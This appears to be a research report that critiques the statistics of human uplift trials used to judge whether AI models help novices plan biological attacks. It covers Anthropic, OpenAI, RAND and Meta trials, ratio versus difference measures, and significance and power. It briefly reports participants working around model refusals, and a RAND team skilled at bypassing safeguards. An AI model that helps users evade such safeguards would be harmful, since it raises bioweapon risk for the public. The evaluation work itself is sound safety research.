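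To estimate roughly how much chance could affect these results, suppose that individual protocols typically differ from their group's average by 2.5 failures, an assumed figure, not a published one. The difference between two groups of ten would have a margin of error of about 2.2 failures. The gap of 1.0 between the two Opus models would be well within that margin, and the gap of 2.3 between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would barely exceed it. Mythos Preview's own average would be uncertain by about 1.4, so the trial could establish that the model was far from 1.8 but not whether it was above or below the original threshold of 4.5.

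Comparisons with a control group are subject to the same noise. The control group for Mythos Preview had only six people. Anthropic reports that biologists with the model wrote significantly better protocols than this group, which is believable given the size of the improvement. But a sample of six gives a poor estimate of how many critical failures biologists make without AI.

The average score and the number of critical failures mostly moved together in these trials, but not always by similar amounts. Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 had almost the same average score, 0.50 and 0.52, but critical failures per protocol fell from 8.4 to 6.6. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have missed that drop. A high score also didn't guarantee a workable protocol. *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview tests, reports an average score of 0.68 for protocols the model wrote alone, two and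 a half times the control group's 0.27, but each of those protocols still contained three to five critical failures.

Two other Anthropic trials, both concerned with more advanced threats than the novice threshold covers, required complete success. In one, twenty molecular biologists with PhDs designed new biological workflows. Anthropic decided in advance to treat the result as worrying only if the groups with and without the model differed significantly and at least some participants fully succeeded. The group with the model scored about twice as high on average, and an evaluator using only the average score would have reported just that. However, the graders did not broadly judge any single plan likely to succeed.

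In the other trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop a threat scenario, and one credible plan to which the model had contributed substantially would have been enough for concern. This standard judges the most successful participant, who may well matter more than the typical one, but the result depends heavily on how many people take part. If 5% of such biologists could produce a credible plan, a trial of ten would find at least one only 40% of the time, while a trial of a hundred almost certainly would.

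Anthropic's published list of evaluations for Mythos 5 includes a scenario trial but not the protocol trial. In the scenario trial, none of the five teams of three produced a plan without critical gaps, yet Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached the novice threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, explains that the company ran no uplift trials because the model did not advance the frontier, but still applied the protections for the novice threshold. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, Anthropic already treats several Claude models as having reached the novice threshold, so its assessment focuses on whether models can replace or speed up expert researchers. The review urges the company to expand its trials with people.

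### Whether a remaining critical failure is enough to clear a model

A critical failure in every protocol is some reason to think a model has not crossed the threshold, since an attempt that follows such a protocol exactly will fail. Anthropic used a version of this argument for Opus 4.5, noting that the model was more helpful than its predecessors but "still produced critical errors that yielded non-viable protocols". By the same reasoning, Mythos Preview would also fall below the threshold, because none of its users wrote a complete protocol and all but two made at least four critical failures.

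In small trials, this reasoning is weak even if its premises are accepted. If none of twelve people writes a flawless protocol, the true share of people who would could still be as high as about 22%, far more than most decision-makers would tolerate.

A more practical objection is that attackers are not bound by the rules of the trial. They can spend months instead of 16 hours, discover that something has gone wrong, try again and ask for help. Two groups with the same average can differ greatly in how much they would gain from this. Suppose participants in both groups average four critical failures. In one group, everybody fails the same four gates, so further drafts contain the same errors. In the other, the failures are scattered at random, and 22% of participants fail each gate. At nearly every gate, at least one of three independent drafts from that group would be correct. Someone who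 could recognise the correct version of each step could combine the drafts into a protocol with an average of only 0.2 critical failures.

However, novices find it hard to recognise the correct version. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that this impression might arise partly because people miss errors outside their own field. In the scenario trial, graders found cases in which the model elaborated on an unworkable idea without questioning it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 also recovers poorly when someone points out its errors. A novice who gets a wrong answer from such a model and asks it for help may get a more detailed version of the same mistake.

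Help from other people is a stronger reason for concern, but it applies to fewer attackers. Most experts who worked with Mythos Preview could reach a plan they judged to have only narrow gaps, but they thought closing those gaps still required substantial outside expertise. An attacker with access to that expertise is no longer the isolated novice the threshold was written for. The model could still help such a person by reducing a general need for expert guidance to two or three specific questions, which are easier to ask without arousing suspicion.

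People without the model can also retry. In the chain with the hard fifth step, five tries per step raised the success rate from 0.13% to 8.5% without any AI. A decision-maker who assumes that people with the model will keep trying has to assume the same of the control group, and may then find that the model adds less than it seemed to when each person had a single attempt. The exception is a model that helps with the hardest step or makes each retry more effective than the last.

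A remaining critical failure is therefore good evidence that a model is below the threshold only if nearly everyone fails at the same step, has difficulty noticing the failure and can't repair it with the model's help. An average such as 4.3 can't establish any of this. Developers could publish the pass rate at each gate, identifying the gates only by number, which would at least show whether the failures cluster. They could also test persistence by telling participants in both groups that their protocol would fail, but not where, and giving them a second round. The share who then repaired every critical failure, with and without the model, would be a much better measure of what a determined person could do.

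## Choosing between relative and absolute gains

After choosing an endpoint, a decision-maker can compare the two groups' results as a ratio (relative gain) or a difference (absolute gain). Anthropic has mostly used ratios. In 2025 it published numerical thresholds for trials in which people wrote plans for a hypothetical biological weapons project, and no developer has given clearer figures for judging a trial with novices. Few other developers had run such a trial, and when the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025, it listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

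### The acquisition trials of 2025

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, using the two-day planning exercise that Deloitte marked. Each group had 8 to 10 people. Participants with Claude could also use its extended reasoning and research tools, but received no advice on how to use them.

In its threat analysis, Anthropic put the threshold for significant additional risk at a "total uplift" of 5× or a "raw uplift" of 0.8. An uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable, and one between 2.8× and 5× would be inconclusive.

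Anthropic had used the same 5× and 2.8× thresholds a few months earlier. Its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes two 12-hour trials spread over two days, one with outside participants and one with Anthropic employees. It explains that the thresholds referred to a "real-world" trial. Anthropic applied similar figures to written plans to be conservative, although it considered such plans much weaker evidence.

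| Trial | Control score | Score with the model | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, outside participants | 24% | 50% | 2.1 | 26 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic employees | 27% | 57% | 2.1 | 30 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 42% | 1.70 | 17 points |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 2.53 | 38 points |

Opus 4 was below the 2.8× line, but Anthropic thought the result was too close to rule out that the model had reached the novice threshold, so it released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4, a smaller model, had not reached the threshold. The Sonnet 4 group had used an earlier version that was probably less capable than the final one.

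For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had also preregistered an absolute standard. An average score of 80% among people using the model would indicate that it had reached the threshold, while a score below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong. One employee scored 91%, but Anthropic reports that nobody in either trial produced a convincing plan without critical failures. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) describes these as small experiments and adds that the outside participants used two preview versions of the model. The ratio of 2.1 is therefore a rough result for related versions of the model.

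Deloitte also updated its rubric after the trial, and under the new version Anthropic puts the uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1.53×. The new rubric may well be better, but the threshold stayed at 2.8×. If the old rubric had raised Opus 4's score in the same proportion as Sonnet's, Opus 4 would have scored about 3.5×.

Ratios of marks are especially sensitive to easy questions. A ratio makes sense when zero means "nothing achieved", but the zero on a rubric depends on which items its writers included. Suppose 10 of the 100 marks in the Opus 4 trial were for items that every participant got right. If the graders dropped those items and rescaled the rest, the averages would fall from 25% and 63% to about 17% and 59%. The relative uplift would rise from 2.5 to 3.5 and cross the threshold, while the absolute uplift would rise only from 38 to 42 points.

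### The ceiling

If the maximum score is 100% and the control group averages 25%, relative uplift cannot exceed 4×, even if everyone with the model writes a perfect plan. An uplift of 5× would require an average score of 125%.

Ho and Berg (2025) made this criticism in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI published soon after the release of Opus 4. They acknowledged that the line might make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores or the rubric, or explained where the lines came from. They accepted that a rubric may contain dangerous information, but keeping the range secret is hard to defend. They also noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had set no clear risk thresholds for their individual tests, so Anthropic was open to this criticism partly because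 it had disclosed more.

A given relative uplift is possible only if the control score is no higher than 100% divided by that uplift. The limit is 20% for a 5× uplift and about 36% for 2.8×. All the control groups in the table scored between 24% and 27%, so a 2.8× uplift was possible, requiring an average score of about 70%, but a 5× uplift was not.

The alternative threshold, a raw uplift of 0.8, has the same problem under two possible definitions of "raw uplift". If it means the score with the model minus the score without it, a control group at 25% would again put the threshold out of reach, because the group with the model would have to score 105%. Ho and Berg suggest that Anthropic may instead have divided this difference by the score with the model. On that definition, Opus 4 has a raw uplift of 0.6, but a raw uplift of 0.8 is equivalent to 5×, so the same ceiling applies.

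A third possibility is that Anthropic meant an average raw score of 0.8 in the group with the model. That would match the 80% it had preregistered for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its chart of the Opus 4 results calls the average marks "raw scores". Anthropic has not confirmed this reading, but it is the only one of the three under which the threshold could be reached. From a control score of 25%, an average of 80% is a relative uplift of 3.2 and an absolute uplift of 55 points. But an average score alone doesn't measure how much the model helped. If the control group had scored 78% with the internet alone, the model would have needed to add only two points to cross the threshold.

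The ceiling also weakens the argument that the lines were conservative. Suppose that 0.1% of real attempts succeed without a model. A very helpful model could multiply that rate by 20, to 2%, but a written trial with a control score of 25% could never show more than a 4× gain. A written trial may overstate how much a model helps real attackers, as Anthropic assumed, or it may understate the relative gain.

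Absolute uplift has a ceiling too. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk* (2025) reports that in the company's 2024 laboratory trial, which had only eight participants, even those without Claude did surprisingly well on every task. If a control group scores 90%, no model can add more than 10 points or multiply the score by more than about 1.1, so measuring a larger uplift requires a harder task.

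An odds ratio has no ceiling, but it can't be compared with a line meant for relative uplift. If 25% and 63% were success rates instead of average marks, the odds ratio would be 5.1, which is above Anthropic's upper line, but the relative uplift would still be 2.5. The 4.16 from a study that gave novices written biology questions is also an odds ratio. A developer that writes "5×" into a policy should specify which ratio it means.

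### How precise the 2.53× was

Anthropic gives the scores as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13% but doesn't explain the "± 13%" in its account of the trial. It could be the standard deviation, which describes how far individual participants typically were from their group's average, or the standard error, which describes how much that average would typically vary if Anthropic repeated the trial with new people. It could also be half the width of a 95% confidence interval. The intervals below are approximate calculations from the published averages, not figures from Anthropic, and they assume nine people in each group where group size affects the result.

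| Meaning of "± 13%" | 95% interval for relative uplift | 95% interval for absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.8 to 3.6 | 26 to 50 points |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 20 to 56 points |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 2 to 74 points |

The standard error is the least plausible reading. It would imply a split something like two of the nine people in the control group scoring 95% without any AI and the other seven scoring 5%. That is hard to believe when every participant in the trial made critical errors.

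All three intervals for relative uplift include 2.8, so the trial could not establish whether Opus 4 was above or below the lower line. Anthropic was right not to treat 2.53 as a pass. For Sonnet 4, if "±" means the standard deviation, the interval is about 1.2 to 2.5, which is entirely below the line. If it means the half-width of a 95% interval, the range is 0.9 to 3.0, and the trial alone doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was below the line either. Anthropic had other evidence for its conclusion about Sonnet 4, including expert testers who found the model clearly weaker than Opus 4, but readers can't tell how much the trial contributed without knowing what "±" means.

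The trial would also have been inconclusive if it had used absolute uplift. With a control score of 25%, the 2.8× line is equivalent to a gain of 45 points, which is also inside all three intervals. The two measures respond differently when the control group scores low by chance. If the controls had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the relative uplift would have risen from 2.5 to 3.2. If the people with the model had averaged five points less, it would have fallen only to 2.3. The absolute uplift would have changed by five points in either case.

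### When almost nobody succeeds without the model

This sensitivity becomes extreme when the endpoint is success and the control group's success rate is close to zero, which is normal for tasks hard enough to be worth testing. In an invented trial with 50 people in each group, one person succeeds without the model and five succeed with it. The relative uplift is 5, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 41. If one more person in the control group had succeeded, it would have been 2.5. If nobody in the control group had succeeded, it would have been undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

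Statisticians usually correct for this by adding half a success and half a failure to each group before dividing. With no successes in the control group and five in the other, this gives a relative uplift of 11. Adding a whole success and a whole failure instead gives 6. Both corrections are acceptable, so whether the result crossed a 10× threshold would depend on which one the analyst chose. The absolute uplift would vary only modestly across the same three versions of the trial, at 6, 8 or 10 points.

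Anthropic would have had this problem in its trials if it had counted only plans without critical failures. Neither group produced any, so the relative uplift would have been zero divided by zero. The absolute uplift would have been zero points, but trials with groups this small could easily miss a real gain. Comparing average marks avoids the division by zero. Participants with Opus 4 averaged two and a half times as many marks as the other group, but that does not mean they were two and a half times as likely to succeed.

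### The year of the baseline

Both measures depend on what the control group is allowed to use, and developers have chosen different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic has used those available in 2023. Anthropic kept the 2023 baseline for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, explaining that AI models were much less capable in 2023.

Organisers can't recreate the conditions of 2023 for a control group. Even if they forbid chatbots, participants can still find AI-written text on the internet. Anthropic argues for comparing a model with the most easily accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet. Its phrase "basic internet resources" doesn't specify how much AI-written text the control group could see.

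The effect could have changed whether Opus 4 crossed the 2.8× line. If people with the internet of 2023 had averaged 20% on the same task, and the group with Claude had still averaged 63%, the relative uplift would have been 3.2× and the absolute uplift 43 points. With the Claude group at 63%, any control score below 22.5% would have put the model above the line. If AI-written search results instead raised the control score to 40%, the relative uplift would be only 1.6× and the absolute uplift 23 points.

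Giving the control group more time has a similar effect, as the virology protocol trials show. Anthropic found that the controls in the Opus 4.5 trial, who had four days instead of two, scored higher than those in the Opus 4 trial, so it compared each model with the controls from its own trial. The scores it first reported imply averages of about 27% for the earlier controls and 34% for the later ones. From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the relative uplift barely rose, from 1.82 to 1.97, so somebody following only that ratio would have missed that the absolute uplift grew by almost half, from 22 to 33 points.

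Measuring uplift from a fixed year, such as 2023, counts everything AI has added since then, including a series of small gains. If four successive models each multiplied novices' success by 1.5, together they would multiply it by about five. But a novice who lost access to the newest model could still use other companies' models, so today's tools are the better baseline for estimating what one developer's safeguards would achieve.

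A fixed baseline year is more defensible for a threshold, because otherwise every developer could truthfully report a small gain over its competitors while total uplift kept growing. A trial could include two control groups, one using today's internet and the other using a version with as much AI-written material as possible filtered out. This would require about 50% more participants, but it would show how much the result depends on the baseline.

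### The case for each measure

The best argument for relative uplift is that it can carry over from one stage to a whole attack, because independent stages that the model doesn't help with cancel out of the ratio, as the hard fifth step did in the five-step chain. An evaluator doesn't need to know how many people would fail at later stages. This is a considerable advantage for a developer such as Anthropic, which admits that it isn't sure how uplift in a trial translates into uplift in the real world and relies on a probabilistic model for its best estimates. But the argument applies to success rates, so it doesn't justify carrying over a ratio of average marks.

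The formula for expected harm requires absolute uplift, which remains usable when nobody in the control group succeeds. However, an evaluator has to adjust it for every stage that the trial left out. It can also make an important change look negligible. If a model raised the success rate from 0.01% to 0.1%, the gain would be only 0.09 percentage points, but among the 20 million science graduates in Righetti's estimate, that would mean 18,000 more people succeeding.

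The two can be converted into each other if the control group's success rate is known:

tolerated relative uplift = 1 + (tolerated absolute uplift ÷ control success rate)

Suppose a decision-maker tolerates an absolute uplift of 3 percentage points, close to what Righetti's central values allow for one additional epidemic per thousand years. If 1% of novices succeed without the model, the tolerated relative uplift is 4×. If 5% succeed, it is 1.6×, and if 25% succeed, it is 1.12×. Anthropic's 2.8× corresponds to 3 points when the control success rate is about 1.7%, but at a rate of 5% it would permit an increase of 9 points. A fixed ratio therefore allows a model to add more danger when novices are already more capable, which is hard to justify if the aim is to limit the added harm.

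One option is to use both measures. The table applies two invented thresholds, a relative uplift of 2 and an absolute uplift of 5 points, to four invented models.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift | Lines crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 10 | 0.09 points | Relative only |
| 2% | 12% | 6 | 10 points | Both |
| 60% | 70% | 1.2 | 10 points | Absolute only |
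| 10% | 12% | 1.2 | 2 points | Neither |

If a model counts as dangerous only when it crosses both the relative and the absolute threshold, a developer will not impose strict safeguards because of a tenfold increase in something that remains very rare. But the model that raised success from 60% to 70% does not count as dangerous either, even though it enables as many additional people to succeed as the one that raised it from 2% to 12%. If crossing either threshold is enough, both models count, but there are more false positives. Anthropic's upper threshold could be met in either way, by a 5× gain or a raw value of 0.8, whereas its lower threshold was only a ratio.

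It makes more sense to require the relative and absolute measures to agree before drawing a firm conclusion. A model below both lines passes, a model above both has crossed the threshold, and a split result leads to further work. If the success rate rises tenfold from 0.01%, evaluators should measure individual steps, where success is common enough to count, and estimate how many people would try. If it rises from 60% to 70%, they should first find out whether the task is a real obstacle, since most people managed it without the model.

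## Why a non-significant result does not show that a model is safe

The best-known early trials, published in 2024, did not find a statistically significant gain, so they would not trigger stronger safeguards under a threshold that requires one. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* summarized these trials, reporting that every study with an internet-only comparison had found a non-significant increase in risk. Such a result is less reassuring the larger the gain the trial could have missed.

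### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of GPT-4 with 100 participants, which the company believed was the largest of its kind at the time. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience. The other fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course, though they turned out to be more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected. OpenAI randomly gave half of each cohort GPT-4 and the internet and the other half only the internet, so each of the four groups had about 25 members. Participants with only the internet faced disqualification if they used any generative AI.

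Each participant completed five written tasks, one for each stage of a hypothetical weapons project, in a session of up to five hours. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and marked the answers without knowing who had used the model. It gave marks out of 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, and OpenAI recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it. Accuracy meant including all the key steps. Someone who missed a basic step got no credit for the more advanced steps in that part of the task, so the accuracy mark was closer to a count of critical steps than an ordinary average would be.

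| Participants | Version of GPT-4 | Gain in accuracy | Gain in completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Research version without refusals | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | Ordinary version | 0.25 | 0.41 |

OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 for accuracy, its cut-off for increased concern. On almost every task, more people reached 8 with GPT-4 than without it, but neither these differences nor the differences in average scores were statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided at most a mild uplift, and said it didn't know whether an increase of this size was meaningful.

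The students are more like the people a novice threshold concerns than the experts are, but they had the weaker version of the model. They spent a lot of time trying to get around its refusals. An automated text search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. The students' gain of 0.25 may therefore understate how much GPT-4 without safeguards would have helped them. Because the two groups used different versions, the gap between the experts' 0.88 and the students' 0.25 doesn't establish that GPT-4 helps experts more than beginners. On two of the five tasks, even the ordinary version brought the students up to the level of experts who had only the internet.

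### How the analysis decided the verdict

OpenAI compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks and two cohorts, which makes 50 comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, that many would produce two or three false positives on average even if GPT-4 had no effect. OpenAI therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, in this case lowering it from 5% to 0.1%. OpenAI reported that no result was significant at the corrected level.

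However, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference would have been significant. The footnote doesn't specify whether this refers to the experts, the students or both. If OpenAI had chosen total accuracy as its only endpoint before the trial, it would have had to report a significant uplift from the same participants, answers and marks. GPT-4 would then have crossed the threshold under a policy that made significance the trigger.

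The analysis in the footnote drops the correction. It also combines each person's five marks, so bad luck on one task matters less. A rough calculation can separate the effects of these two changes. It assumes that GPT-4 truly raises experts' accuracy by 0.88 marks on every task, that marks on a single task have a standard deviation of 2.5, and that participants' averages over the five tasks have a standard deviation of 1.5. Neither standard deviation is a published figure.

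| What the analyst compares | Chance of significance at 5% | Chance of significance at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Average over five tasks | 67% | 15% |
| One task | 34% | 3% |

Under these assumptions, a single-task comparison with the full correction would detect the gain about 3% of the time, compared with about two-thirds of the time for the analysis in the footnote.

The Bonferroni correction makes sense if any one of the 50 comparisons would count as crossing the threshold. Even then it is stricter than necessary, because the measures are correlated. People who write accurate answers tend to write complete ones too. But the uncorrected result isn't fully trustworthy either, because an analyst who looks at 50 comparisons and then picks total accuracy as the important one has a much higher risk of a false positive than 5%. OpenAI did not name a primary endpoint, so readers can't tell which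 of the two analyses deserves more weight. If it had named one in advance, it could have tested that endpoint at the full 5% significance level and treated the other comparisons as supporting evidence.

### What 25 people per group can detect

The smallest gain that a trial can reliably detect depends on the size of the groups, the limit for significance and the desired power. Measured in standard deviations, it is approximately:

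smallest detectable gain = (z for the limit + z for the power) × √(2 ÷ people per group)

The z values come from the normal distribution. For a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement, z is 1.64 at a limit of 5% and 3.09 at 0.1%. For 80% power, the conventional target, z is 0.84. With 25 people in each group, the square root is 0.283, so the smallest detectable gain is about 0.7 standard deviations at 5% and 1.1 at 0.1%.

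These are large effects. A gain of 0.7 standard deviations would put the average participant with the model ahead of about 76% of the control group, and a gain of 1.1 ahead of about 86%. If average marks had a standard deviation of 1.5, as assumed above, the two gains would be about 1.1 and 1.7 marks out of 10. OpenAI warned that the trial could detect "only very large effect sizes".

Under the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0 to 1.7 marks for the experts' gain and −0.6 to 1.1 for the students'. GPT-4 could have slightly hindered the students or helped them by more than the best estimate of the experts' gain.

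The cut-off of 8 marks was an even less sensitive test. If 4 of the 25 controls reached it on some task, about 10 of the 25 people with GPT-4 would have to reach it for the difference to be significant at 5%, a gain of 24 percentage points. At 0.1%, about 15 would have to, a gain of 44 points. A decision-maker might tolerate a larger gain on a written task than in a laboratory, but someone who would tolerate only 3 or 5 points of uplift learns very little from a trial that would usually fail to detect a gain of 20.

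### The RAND and Meta trials

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a trial at RAND, an American research organisation, of two unnamed models from summer 2023. Twelve teams of three wrote attack plans for four scenarios, with up to 80 hours per person over seven weeks. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a model. RAND aimed to give each team a strategist, a member with biology experience and a member who knew language models, so these were not novice teams.

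Eight experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. RAND took the square root of the product of the two scores, so that a plan with a very low score on either one scored badly overall. Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52 and teams with a model averaged 3.30, a difference of −0.22 (p = 0.64). None of the plans was satisfactory.

Each team produced one plan, so the main comparison was between eight plans and four. Reviews often give the sample size as 45 people, which includes three additional teams that weren't part of that comparison. Calculated from the published scores, the 95% interval for the effect of a model is about −1.2 to 0.8 points. Despite the small sample, this makes a gain of a full point unlikely for teams like these, because the estimate happened to fall below zero. For one of the models alone, the estimate was 0.12 points and the interval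 reaches about 2, so that model could have helped considerably.

Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point. That is roughly the smallest measured difference that would have been significant, so their test would have missed a true gain of 1.0 about half the time. A true gain would have had to be about 1.4 to have an 80% chance of being detected. They also estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 would require ten times as many teams, which seems too few. Precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, and judging from the published scores, a difference of 0.22 would need about 16 times as many teams just to reach significance.

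The teams also used models with their safeguards on. One model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to ordinary searching. The trial was therefore more a test of the products available in 2023 than of what the same models could have done without refusals. Of the three additional teams, two had little biology or language-model experience, and they came last and third from last of the fifteen although both had a model. The third team, which was skilled at bypassing safeguards, came first, but its success came mostly from careful reading of published research, and its plan skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores. RAND concluded that the make-up of a team probably mattered more than access to a model. With only four control teams, one unusually weak or strong team can hide a real effect.

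RAND nevertheless concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of the time. The report's more cautious statement, that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", is much easier to defend.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a trial in which Meta gave teams of two six hours to write a plan for a biological or chemical attack. Some teams had no formal training, while others had moderate scientific or operational experience. All teams had the internet, and those outside the control group also had Llama 3 with web search, tools for running code and a library of several hundred scientific papers. Experts scored each plan on four stages. Meta found "no significant uplift" and assessed the risk from releasing the model as low.

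Meta adds that a power analysis in a preliminary study showed that the sample was large enough. But whether a sample is large enough depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect, and Meta doesn't give that size. It also omits the number of teams, their scores and the confidence interval, so readers can't calculate how large an effect the result rules out. Meta could have published the number of teams without revealing anything dangerous, and in the same paper it reported that 62 volunteers took part in a trial on cyberattacks.

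Meta reported that the result also held for each version of the model and for biological and chemical scenarios separately. This adds little reassurance, because each subgroup has fewer teams than the whole trial, which makes a real gain easier to miss. Meta also made the model available to download, so it could not have withdrawn every copy if a later trial had found a large uplift.

| Trial | Main comparison | Estimated gain | Upper end of 95% interval |
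|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, experts | About 25 people against 25 | 0.88 marks out of 10 | About 1.7, on the assumed spread of marks |
| OpenAI, students | About 25 people against 25 | 0.25 marks out of 10 | About 1.1, on the same assumption |
| RAND | 8 teams against 4 | −0.22 on a 9-point scale | About 0.8 |
| Meta | Not published | Not published | Unknown |

Tallying non-significant results as evidence of safety overstates how strong that evidence is. If three trials each have a 30% chance of detecting a real gain, all three will miss it about a third of the time. A tally also ignores the size and direction of each estimate. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* summarizes every study as finding a non-significant increase, but RAND estimated a decrease, while OpenAI estimated increases for both cohorts.

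### Which error costs more

After its trial, OpenAI argued that in tests of dangerous capabilities, false negatives may do far more harm than false positives. Many statistical methods are designed to prevent false positives, because science suffers when researchers publish effects that aren't real.

We can use the assumptions above to estimate how much this matters. Suppose 100 models each go through a trial like OpenAI's comparison of experts. Twenty raise average accuracy by 0.88 marks, an increase the decision-maker considers dangerous, and the other eighty have no effect.

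| Limit for the p-value | Dangerous models missed, out of 20 | Harmless models flagged, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17 | Fewer than 1 |
| 5% | 7 | 4 |
| 20% | 2 | 16 |

Relaxing the significance limit from 0.1% to 5% catches ten more dangerous models and wrongly flags four more harmless ones. The stricter limit would be better only if a false positive were more than two and a half times as bad as a false negative, and hardly anyone concerned about biological weapons would think so. Relaxing the limit further, to 20%, is worthwhile if a false negative is about three times as bad as a false positive, and many people would put the ratio much higher. The best limit also depends on what share of models are dangerous. If only one in a hundred were, a 20% limit would produce about 20 false positives for every dangerous model it caught.

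*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which proposes standards for uplift studies, agrees that false negatives are the more serious error and calls for reversing the usual priorities of behavioural science. It recommends enough participants for 95% power to detect the smallest effect of safety concern, with the significance threshold kept at 5%. This would cut the chance of a false negative from the conventional 20% to 5%, which is a large improvement but only makes it equal to the chance of a false positive. The paper also recommends lenient corrections for multiple comparisons and publishing both corrected and uncorrected p-values. If OpenAI had followed this advice, the significant result for total accuracy would have appeared beside the main finding instead of in a footnote.

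### What the significance requirement protects against

The strongest reason to keep some statistical requirement is that chance alone can produce a difference between groups. If a model has no effect at all, the group that uses it will still score higher about half the time. A rule that treated every positive difference as uplift would therefore flag half of all harmless models, and developers would soon stop taking it seriously. RAND's trial shows how easily chance could mislead. One of its models was associated with a 0.88-point gain in operational feasibility on the 9-point scale, but each group contained only four teams, and the same model was also associated with worse biological plans.

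A trial with many endpoints is more likely to produce a false positive. If OpenAI's 50 comparisons had been independent, the chance of at least one at the 5% significance level would have been 92%. The measures overlap, which lowers that figure but doesn't eliminate the problem. Someone who wanted to show that GPT-4 was dangerous could probably have found one alarming comparison, and someone who wanted to release it could point to the correction for multiple comparisons. Choosing the significance level in advance constrains both of them, which is valuable when the organisation that runs the trial also profits from the model.

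Requiring a statistically significant result gives drug companies and AI developers opposite incentives. A drug company must show a significant benefit before it can sell a drug, so running too small a trial hurts its chances. An AI developer whose safeguards depend on a significant uplift can get a more reassuring result by collecting less evidence. It can avoid a significant finding by recruiting fewer people, adding endpoints and then correcting for all of them, or using a model that refuses half the questions. A developer could do any of these without being dishonest. Small trials are cheaper and faster, and OpenAI had a good safety reason to limit the size of its own, since every additional participant learns something about biological threats.

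Significance testing is therefore still worth doing, but a non-significant result should not be enough to clear a model. A significant gain on an endpoint chosen in advance is good evidence that the model helps. If the gain is not significant, the decision-maker still needs to check whether the confidence interval includes gains they would consider dangerous. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends a formal version of this check, an equivalence test, which checks whether the data place the effect within limits set beforehand. The rule-out test works the same way but needs only the upper limit. RAND's result might pass such a test if the tolerated uplift were 1 point on its scale, but would fail if it were half a point.

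### When a trivial gain is significant

Large trials can produce the opposite mistake. As the groups grow, the smallest difference that counts as significant shrinks towards zero. If marks have a standard deviation of 1.5, a trial with 5,000 people in each group would usually find a gain of 0.1 marks out of 10 significant. Such a gain might come from slightly tidier answers and make no difference to anyone's chance of building a weapon. If significance were the trigger, the developer would have to add strong safeguards only because its trial was large enough to detect the gain.

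No trial of this kind has had 10,000 participants, but the same problem arises in much smaller ones. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 527 red teams, groups that play attackers, in three arms. If the arms were equal, each had about 176 teams. If marks also varied as much as was assumed for OpenAI's trial, a gain of about 0.26 marks out of 10 would be significant in an uncorrected one-sided test. OpenAI's students gained almost exactly that much. The same gain would therefore count as "no significant uplift" in a trial with 25 people per group and as "significant uplift" in one with 176, although the danger would be identical.

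The larger trial avoided this problem by comparing its results with a threshold for the size of the uplift. Overall uplift was below the threshold, but uplift for radiological weapons was slightly above it. Biological weapons were the least concerning. A threshold of this kind still has to be justified, but enlarging the trial doesn't make a small gain more likely to cross it. It only makes it clearer whether the model is above or below the threshold.

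## How many participants a trial needs: the 2025 laboratory trial

Most of the 2024 trials, which scored written plans, had too few participants to detect anything but a large gain. In the summer of 2025, a much longer trial had novices do laboratory work instead. Its organisers calculated beforehand how many participants they needed and recruited roughly that many. But Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that far fewer participants finished the work than the calculation had assumed, so the trial could not reliably detect even a doubling.

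This was the trial of 153 novices whose success rates most forecasters overestimated. The nonprofit that ran it considers it the largest and longest of its kind, and also published a shorter account, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The organisers recruited adults around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects and about a third from other scientific or technical ones, so most had what the developers call a "basic technical background".

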